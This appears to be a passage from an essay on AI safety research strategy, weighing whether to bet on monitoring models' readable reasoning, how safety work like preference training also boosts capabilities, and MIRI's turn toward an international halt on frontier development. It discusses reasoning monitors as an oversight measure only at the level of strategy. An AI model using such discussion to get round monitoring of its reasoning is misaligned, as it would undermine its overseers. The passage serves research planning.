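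One objection to the whole calculation is that it treats p as fixed, when research can change which systems get built. Suppose the probability of readable reasoning is 35%, so that monitoring it is worth 3.5, less than the alternative. If work on monitoring would itself raise the probability to 45%, that work would be worth 4.5, more than the alternative. This could happen if a company came to depend on its monitors, because switching to a model with unreadable reasoning would then mean giving them up. Korbak and colleagues were trying to achieve something like this when they asked developers to take monitoring into account.

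The size of the effect depends on who is choosing. A company that designs leading models can largely decide whether its own models reason in text, although competitors may force it to switch if the alternative works much better. For a doctoral student, p is nearly fixed. A large group of researchers is in between, and its members could each reasonably give up on an approach that would have succeeded if they had all kept working on it.

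Safety research can also change AI systems in ways the researchers did not want. OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Training on human preferences made models easier to direct but also much more useful, which attracted customers and investment. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged a similar risk in their own agenda, since a better theory of reasoning could help people build any kind of intelligent system, though they expected it to help far more with building aligned ones. A complete calculation of the research's benefits would subtract this harm, but estimating the harm requires another forecast about which ingredients are holding AI back.

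MIRI has taken the objection furthest. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) says that the institute had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about agreements between governments to halt frontier development for a very long time. That strategy tries to change the probabilities directly, by preventing the systems for which no approach is ready. It also depends on a forecast about ingredients. If dangerous systems need enormous compute, governments can find and count the chips, but a long halt would be much harder to enforce if better algorithms kept reducing the compute required.
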